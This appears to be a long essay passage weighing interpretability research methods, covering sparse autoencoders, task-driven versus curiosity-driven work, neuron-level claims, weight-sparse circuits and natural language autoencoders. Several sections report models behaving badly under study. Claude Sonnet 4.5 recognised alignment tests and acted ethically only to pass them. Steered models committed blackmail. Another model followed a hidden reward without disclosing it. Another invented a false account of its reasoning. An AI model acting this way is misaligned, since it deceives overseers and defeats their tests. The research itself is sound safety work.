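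They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training data didn't contain. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

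This was partly because the autoencoder lost information. When a linear probe used the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Someone who tested only on familiar data would have thought the reconstruction was good enough.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. The sparse autoencoders' failure to match the probe is more informative than their failure to beat it, because Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected sparse autoencoders to do well.

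A result on one task might still reflect an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with five ordinary methods on 113 datasets, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. The difference between the two scores is what a practitioner would gain from having a sparse autoencoder.

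With plenty of clean training data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because the probe that does best on validation data sometimes does worse than another probe on test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that they thought would favour interpretable features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better than autoencoder probes on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

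They examined one of these failures, on the task of detecting the phrase "living room". Among the eight features that best separated the training examples, one fired on mentions of living rooms and another on materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed prompts by 0.024. Some of the features had evidently matched the training data by accident, a problem sparse features were supposed to prevent.

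In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe being misled repeatedly by early successes that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. Results on other tasks were also negative. One study found autoencoder features less effective than existing methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. In the AxBench comparison by Wu and colleagues, steering with the features worked far worse than prompting.

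### Where sparse autoencoders helped

The positive results are narrower. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which ablating features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Google DeepMind's essay mentions classifiers for personal information that worked better with autoencoder features, but not on English-only data. SHIFT also counted as a success until someone tried deleting the gendered words instead.

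Sparse autoencoders have a better record at finding things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an autoencoder, by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe gave its highest scores.

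Another discovery came from a study of why models make up facts. The researchers used an autoencoder and found features that fire on a name depending on whether the model has information about that person or thing. Nobody had thought of this hypothesis beforehand, so they tested it by steering with the features. This made the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

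Google DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a labelled dataset. The team cut back its work on autoencoders. Later work on choosing and labelling features made autoencoders much better at steering, but they still don't generally beat prompting, so the 2026 results haven't reversed this judgement.

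### Two weeks of exploration, then a prediction

Nanda and colleagues concluded from this experience that some interpretability projects should start from a task. In one project they supervised, the aim was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. The researchers used the task to judge when to give up on a method. Several methods failed before they found that ablating the unwanted concepts during training worked.

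Other projects start from curiosity, and for these the essay recommends a limit:

1. Start in a setting where a discovery would probably matter, such as a reasoning model or a real case of deception. Very small models are a riskier choice because their quirks may not carry over.
2. Fix the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is.
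3. Turn the finding into a prediction that could fail, and don't phrase it purely in interpretability terms.
4. If no such prediction turns up, drop the project. A team that wants to continue can extend the period once, again with a fixed end.

The third step rules out a claim such as "this feature is causally important and seems to represent awareness of being tested", because evidence for it depends on accepting the feature's label. "Steering with a vector built from prompts about tests increases blackmail" is a better claim because even somebody who doubts the label can check it. The prediction doesn't have to concern a useful product or beat every other method. But when the contribution is a new method, comparison with baselines is crucial, according to the essay.

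Researchers on one project compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it came from, measuring how far their next-token probabilities differed at each token. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied "Wait", the original model continued fairly well. This suggested that it could already backtrack but was bad at predicting when to.

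To test this, the researchers generated the text with the original model and used the reasoning model only to determine when the original model should backtrack. They triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this test at the start, and the essay explicitly allows researchers to choose the task after seeing their findings.

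Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to support. A commenter on their essay asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the field would gain more from a shift toward directed work. They also treat the two weeks as a point for deciding whether to continue, and accept longer periods for work with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of network.

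### Exploring first and testing last

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who led the study of the Dallas prompt, works with fewer limits. According to Google DeepMind's essay, which describes his approach with his help, his team picks an interesting question and tries probes, features and steering until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds downstream tasks useful mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them too early.

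His team's best-known result concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Before the release, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which place a model in situations where it could misbehave. The measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score therefore couldn't show how the model would behave when it believed the situation was real.

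Lindsey's team built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations during the tests, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

In a footnote to the essay, Nanda and colleagues consider another explanation, that the vector carries concepts related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests. If so, Sonnet 4.5 might never have misbehaved on its own, and steering would have created the behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened, but the rise from 0% to 8% fits both explanations.

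Two other findings make the alternative worth testing. The essay reports that many vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail. If only awareness of the test had kept the model from blackmail, these vectors should have led to it too, unless the model still recognised the test without saying so. In the "desperation" experiment described earlier, amplifying a single feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail, so steering can cause such behaviour by means other than reducing a model's awareness of being tested.

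To check whether the vector only removes suspicion or also adds misalignment, a tester could apply it to everyday requests where suspecting a test gives the model no reason to behave differently. Harmful answers to these requests should become more common if the vector adds misalignment, and otherwise stay about as rare as before. Trying several vectors made from unrelated pairs of prompts would also help, since they are less likely to share the same unwanted concept. Without such results, the 8% is only the rate under this particular intervention and a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in normal use. The original 0% is doubtful regardless of the 8%, because the model was recognising the tests.

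This case supports both sides. Nanda and colleagues present it as a good example of working on a task, because the vector solved a problem that Anthropic had with its tests. But the project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Optimising for more blackmail would also have been a mistake. A team that searched for the vector producing the most blackmail would probably have found one that itself causes blackmail, and would have learned nothing about the model's hidden tendencies. The team could safely optimise how well the vector suppressed awareness of tests, as long as they used the misalignment rate only as a measurement.

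In another of Lindsey's projects, led by Christina Lu, the team studied what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chat model plays. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They finally had a task, which was to hold the activation at a high value along this direction and see whether the model became harder to jailbreak and less prone to strange flattery without losing ability.

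A strict two-week limit could have ended this project before it produced any results. Nanda and colleagues accept that the looser approach suits Lindsey's team, for reasons that don't apply to most researchers. The team has early access to new models that nobody else has studied, so it's likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, and its members are unusually good at telling which leads to follow.

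Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team still does basic research on how models think, so the update narrows the disagreement about what to study more than the disagreement about when to bring in a downstream task.

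### How much an early failure should count

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Say a team gives its theory a 20% chance of being right. It expects to pass a downstream test 60% of the time if the theory is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

chance of being right after a pass = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

chance of being right after a failure = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10

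A failure halves the team's confidence, which could easily justify moving on. But a new theory often comes with crude methods. If the team would pass only 20% of the time even with a correct theory, the numbers change:

| Chance of passing if the theory is right | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The failure now lowers confidence in the theory only from 0.20 to 0.18. A team that abandoned the theory at this point would be dropping an idea almost as promising as it was before the test.

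Failures that are each weak evidence can still add up. With a pass rate of 0.2, about seven independent failures bring confidence down to 0.10. Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly. They didn't think any single negative result on sparse autoencoders was strong evidence, but they found it worrying that good results were so hard to find across many tasks. The failures have to be independent, though, and seven teams using the same badly trained autoencoder would mostly be repeating one failure.

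A pass is weaker evidence if the team chooses the task after the exploration. Suppose the team tries five independent tasks and reports whichever one works. With the original pass rates, a false theory now passes at least one task 41% of the time, and a pass raises confidence in the theory to 0.38 instead of 0.60. The team can avoid this problem by reporting every task it tried or by confirming the successful one on new data.

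An early failure is informative when a correct theory would probably have passed. A positive control, such as a model with the behaviour deliberately planted, can show whether the method is ready. The theory also has to imply success on the chosen task. After seeing their results, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, since "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts. That doubt weakens the failure as evidence against the underlying theory more than as evidence against using autoencoders for this purpose.

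The test that Nanda and colleagues require after two weeks is also easier than the ones sparse autoencoders failed. A correct theory can often predict the effect of one intervention long before it leads to a method that beats prompting or fine-tuning. A team can reasonably drop an idea that yields no successful prediction in its first weeks, but give less weight to a loss against the best baseline until the method has matured. By 2025, researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders for more than a year and had chosen tasks they expected to suit the method, so those losses deserved more weight.

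### The 2026 claims about single neurons

Late in 2026, researchers questioned whether sparse autoencoders had ever been necessary. The field had adopted them because a single neuron, one unit in an MLP layer, often fires on inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so they store concepts in overlapping combinations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs.

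These numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations auditors include and what they count as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this by calling the essay a working hypothesis. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models.

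In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reported stronger evidence from interventions on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This shows that the model depends mainly on strong activations, but it doesn't test whether anyone has understood them.

To test how well the neurons were understood, researchers had AI agents write a description of each one, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that comparison is fairly easy, because "fires on text about ships" would pick out passages about the Titanic almost as well as "fires on the Titanic". A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token.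 The researchers removed the real activations and put the simulated ones in their place, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the later layers use from these neurons.

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models to find the share of neurons needed in each to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction from a larger model therefore means accounting for more neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

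In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they add to the activation as well as by what makes them fire, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that make it fire seem unrelated, and the automatic description of them doesn't include the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

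Shone and Dunlap (2026) also ran a downstream test, the kind of test that came late for sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their activating passages and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Search is therefore the fair baseline only when there is no labelled data, since a trained classifier is usually the better choice otherwise.

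Neurons worked about as well for steering as trained methods, with no extra training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model, and examine models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

These are better early results than sparse autoencoders had, and they came within weeks of Cammarata's essay. They are more direct evidence that many neurons are usable than that 90% have one main job, because a researcher who picks the most promising neurons for a task can succeed even if most of the others are unreadable. Future tests of sparse autoencoders can also use neurons as another baseline, since a dictionary that takes a lot of computing power to train should at least do better than the neurons already in the model.

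## Whether downstream success is the right measure of understanding

The argument about timing assumed that a practical task is the right final test for a theory about a model's internals. In its essay, the Google DeepMind team wants to judge even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network by their results on tasks, not by their approximation error. Other researchers think they can measure understanding directly. Some also fear that judging every project by its uses will steer people away from the most important discoveries.

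### Tests that don't need a task

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of completely understanding how neural networks work. One reason is that behaviour alone often can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. Programmers who switch from print statements to a debugger often discover several wrong assumptions at once, and Gao expects a clear view of a model's internals to have the same effect. The other reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it.

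Researchers with such a distant goal need a way to tell whether they are getting closer. Gao proposes two kinds of test, and neither involves a downstream task.

The simulation test checks explanations of features in the way the previous section described for neurons. Activations predicted from the explanation alone replace the real ones, and the researcher measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. One way to score the result is

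share recovered = (loss with feature ablated − loss with simulated values) / (loss with feature ablated − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, ablation raises it to 2.5 and simulation gives 2.1, the explanation recovers 80% of what the feature contributes.

The circuit test checks a claim that certain components and connections, called a circuit, carry out a task. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit is sufficient, then ablates only the circuit to see whether it is necessary. In a strict version, causal scrubbing, the researcher also swaps values of a component that should be equivalent under the explanation, and gives components that should be irrelevant any value they take on ordinary text. These changes must not hurt the model's performance.

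Replacing the supposedly irrelevant components with their averages is a much more lenient test than causal scrubbing. Suppose a circuit on its own gives the right answer a margin of 0.8, and a component outside it adds either +1 or −1, depending on the text. Fixing that component at its average of 0 leaves the margin at 0.8, so the circuit passes. Under causal scrubbing, the margin is sometimes 1.8 and sometimes −0.2, so the model sometimes answers wrongly and the circuit fails.

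Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker metrics and gradually make them stricter. Gao considers this healthy, because a field far from the top of its scale can still measure progress.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Gao's tests have a similar weakness to the reconstruction scores that Google DeepMind's team gave up on. If an explanation fails to recover 20%, the missing part could be harmless detail or could include the one mechanism that matters for safety.

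### Circuits in models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the circuit test easier to pass by changing the models. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron was then connected to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

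They used 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other component fixed at its average over the training data. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of about 86% has a loss of 0.15. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

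One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. A "quote detector" neuron fires on any opening mark, and a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the place where the string ends.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested to determine whether the model should close one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

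Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind would also accept this result. Their essay's list of tasks that can test understanding includes handcrafted adversarial examples and small changes to a prompt that should have a predictable effect. For a circuit this simple, an explanation that passes Gao's tests also produces the kind of prediction that Nanda's team asks for.

The circuits still do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Values that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable only on some tasks, and letting irrelevant components take any normal value was a much harder test than setting them to averages. The researchers fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

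Scale is a bigger obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They tried to apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. The effect was smaller on a second task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

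### Whether anyone could hold the whole explanation

A reader of Gao's essay replied that full understanding is probably impossible. If the goal is a person who can answer any question about a model, the model contains too much detail about the world for one person to hold. Perhaps the person could look up the relevant detail for each question, but to be sure of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires understanding the whole model. They could accept answers that are merely well supported, but self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make even those hard to get. The reader asked why, in that case, the project should be called ambitious. The reader still liked most of the research and thought much of it more likely than other approaches to carry over to future systems.

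The argument about detail seems convincing to me for human readers. It is weaker against the tests, because a computer can run causal scrubbing on an explanation that no person could remember. Self-repair is a practical problem whose size researchers can measure. When Gao and colleagues deleted their circuits, performance collapsed, so backups did not take over in those models. We don't know whether performance would also collapse in a large dense model, but the evidence on backup heads suggests that it often would not.

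Another reader defended the ambitious goal by pointing out that acting on a partial signal pushes a model to become harder to read, as in the earlier lie-detector example. Someone who understood what had gone wrong inside the model could correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but nobody has yet shown that explanations that pass Gao's tests hold up better under training pressure.

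### Discoveries without a plan

The AI researcher Richard Ngo brought up Newton and Darwin in a comment on Google DeepMind's essay. He objects to choosing projects the way the essay recommends, for example by asking how the work will help, who is best placed to do it and whether it will be useful within ten years. He thinks important scientific work usually comes from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who have to answer these questions first will avoid such work. He later distinguished "engineering-type" approaches to making models safer from "science-type" ones, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and said he wanted more of the latter.

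This objection is stronger against using tasks to choose projects than against using them to check results. Newton could not have foreseen what people would build with mechanics, but his theory predicted planetary motions that anyone could check against the sky. Nanda and colleagues ask little more than such a prediction of a project that aims at understanding. They also set a deadline, and that requirement might have stopped someone like Darwin.

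Marks had already considered a similar case, in which the head of AT&T asks Claude Shannon in 1955 to justify his work on information theory. Shannon could answer that the theory is interesting, or that it has many applications within information theory. Marks prefers a third answer, that the theory solves a problem nobody else can solve, even if it is a toy problem.

A commenter thought the appeal to interest was the better answer. Information theory turned out to be useful far outside its original field, and the commenter argued that its elegance had been the best sign that it would. Marks disagreed because many elegant mathematical structures have no use. He thought that if an elegant theory still has no application after a reasonable time, its elegance is a weak reason to expect one. He accepted that once a theory has enough applications, its elegance may be better evidence of its reach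 than one more application would be.

An example with invented numbers shows what each side could be right about. Suppose 10 of 100 elegant theories will prove widely useful. Eight of those 10 solve a toy problem early on, and so do nine of the other 90. A funder who chooses by elegance alone picks a useful theory 10% of the time. A funder who also requires early success on a toy problem chooses among 17 theories, eight of them useful, and so picks a useful one 47% of the time. But the second funder never supports the remaining two useful theories, and the stricter rule is a mistake if those two would have mattered more than the other eight combined.

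Google DeepMind's team concedes that some of the field should explore freely, and Ngo doesn't claim that everybody should. They disagree about how many researchers should do so and how often a great theory looks useless at first. Famous examples can't show how often that happens, because elegant theories that never proved useful are mostly forgotten.

### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, objects that understanding and intervention are separate measures of success, and that a method can do well on either without the other. The post expects success at intervention to displace understanding as the measure researchers use. Interpretability methods require the extra work of handling activations, yet they compete with methods that don't. The post therefore predicts that the projects that survive will be those that beat prompting, whether or not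 they improved anyone's understanding.

The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic that, according to the post, fails on both measures. The method is a good test of the objection because its developers evaluated it on both.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and has to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close reconstruction. The score is

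variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the distance is 1.0 and the error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

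A bigger problem is that the explanations make many false claims about what the model has just read, and training didn't reduce the rate. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentions. The explanations were more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such record of a model's reasoning, so they can't say how often claims about reasoning are false.

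Steering provides indirect evidence. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the explanations of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Since the edit only changed "reward" to "penalty", it can't have worked by making the model repeat the new word. In a different test, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" succeeded about half the time.

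The team also used the explanations to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate generally fell when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it changed as predicted when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

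These percentages are useful for comparing situations but not as estimates of how often the model is suspicious. The researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentioned a test, so if one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, those errors alone would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model expressed suspicion in its written reasoning more often than suspicion appeared in the explanations.

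The method has some clear successes when judged by how well it guides interventions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

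The method also helped AI agents find the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the proxy task from the section on baselines. Agents that had the explanations but no training data identified the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% for agents with other tools. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the relevant documents, search alone worked well and the explanations added nothing. This supports the earlier suspicion that text search accounted for much of the original success with sparse autoencoders.

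The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers read activations at a layer where earlier work had located features for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the explanations didn't mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals because they had found the old rules unfair to such evidence. This change could have favoured their method.

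The claim that natural language autoencoders fail by both measures therefore seems too strong. The post is right that nobody can trace a sentence in an explanation to a particular part of the activation, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points. They use the explanations to find hypotheses, then check them by other means, such as the search for faulty training examples. A correct hypothesis about why a model answers in Russian improves our understanding of the model, even if the tool used to find it remains opaque.

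### Training an assistant to understand the model

Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce thinks both camps are partly right. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), he agrees with Google DeepMind's side that progress has to show up in predictions about real behaviour. He also agrees with Gao's side that much of a network's computation combines simpler parts, and that a good explanation has to use this structure. He thinks the task-based approach neglects the structure, and that working out a full account by hand is indirect and may be impossible.

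He proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning something about the model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant must pass what it learns through a channel that people can inspect.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reads the activation at each token and keeps the 16 strongest concepts out of 32,768. A decoder then answers a question using only these concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers first trained the pair on web text, with the decoder predicting the words that came next, and then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its users.

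They tested the decoder on behaviour that the model doesn't report accurately. In one test, they asked the model for a very large prime number and hid the answer in the prompt. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than the model did. In another test, they hid a request for dangerous instructions inside a story about a dream. The decoder identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method they tested.

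The 16-concept limit makes the assistant inspectable, but it sometimes made the assistant perform worse. On the prime numbers, a version without the limit did best, and LatentQA, a similar decoder trained without one, came second. On one type of jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the success rate. The two measures therefore conflict, because the version that is hardest to inspect can get the best score. More training data narrowed the gap, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens of training text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder was also better at listing concepts relevant to one the researchers had injected.

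A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct reason. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. About half the time, the decoder mentioned legal liability, although the model usually cites the user's safety. To support the decoder's answer, they note that a concept connected with legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the concept's description also mentions full stops, and harmful requests such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb." end with one. Running the same check on harmless instructions would show whether the concept has anything to do with refusal.

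The decoder's explanation has better support in another case, where the model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. About 30% of the time, the decoder's outputs described the model as considering times and dates. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. That intervention confirms the explanation, which prediction alone could not do.

Steinhardt expects that, with enough data, the assistant would come to understand the model completely. Even then, people would receive only the answers and the short lists of concepts. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal is for people to understand the model or to have reliable answers about it.

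### The practical record

Chris Potts, one of the sceptics about Cammarata's essay, still defends the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists examples to answer the complaint that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, two researchers used a new method for visualising image classifiers to design one that beat all others on a leading benchmark. The discovery of induction heads, which help transformers continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems built by people.

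The record looks better partly because Potts defines interpretability broadly. For example, he includes informal studies of how attention behaves as well as the formal methods sceptics usually have in mind. He admits that, as of August 2025, the field had no success story in AI safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, they did not use any analysis of its activations.

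If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. Soon afterwards, Anthropic used interpretability in this way when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. This work is a better candidate for a success story than anything on Potts's list, though it supports the task-based approach more than the search for full understanding.

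### Facts, priorities and time horizons

Experiments could settle several of these disputes. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important behaviour of a large model, such as refusal or deception. If the resulting circuits passed causal scrubbing, the claim that full explanations are unattainable would be much weaker, at least for narrow behaviours. Researchers could also test a verbalizer on models with a planted, known line of reasoning to see whether its claims about reasoning are as unreliable as its claims about details in the text.

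Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. How many researchers should follow their curiosity depends on how one weighs a missed breakthrough against years of work that lead nowhere. Whether a steering vector that fixes a test counts as interpretability is mostly a matter of definition, and Nanda and colleagues say they don't mind if it doesn't.

Different time horizons explain much of the remaining disagreement. Two people could agree that full understanding has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and still disagree about funding it, if one of them expects to need it in three. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five. One defender of the ambitious approach thinks a research direction should count as promising if it could produce results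 after ten years of effort. The same defender hopes that AI systems will do much of the work, in which case ten years of effort at today's pace might take far less time.
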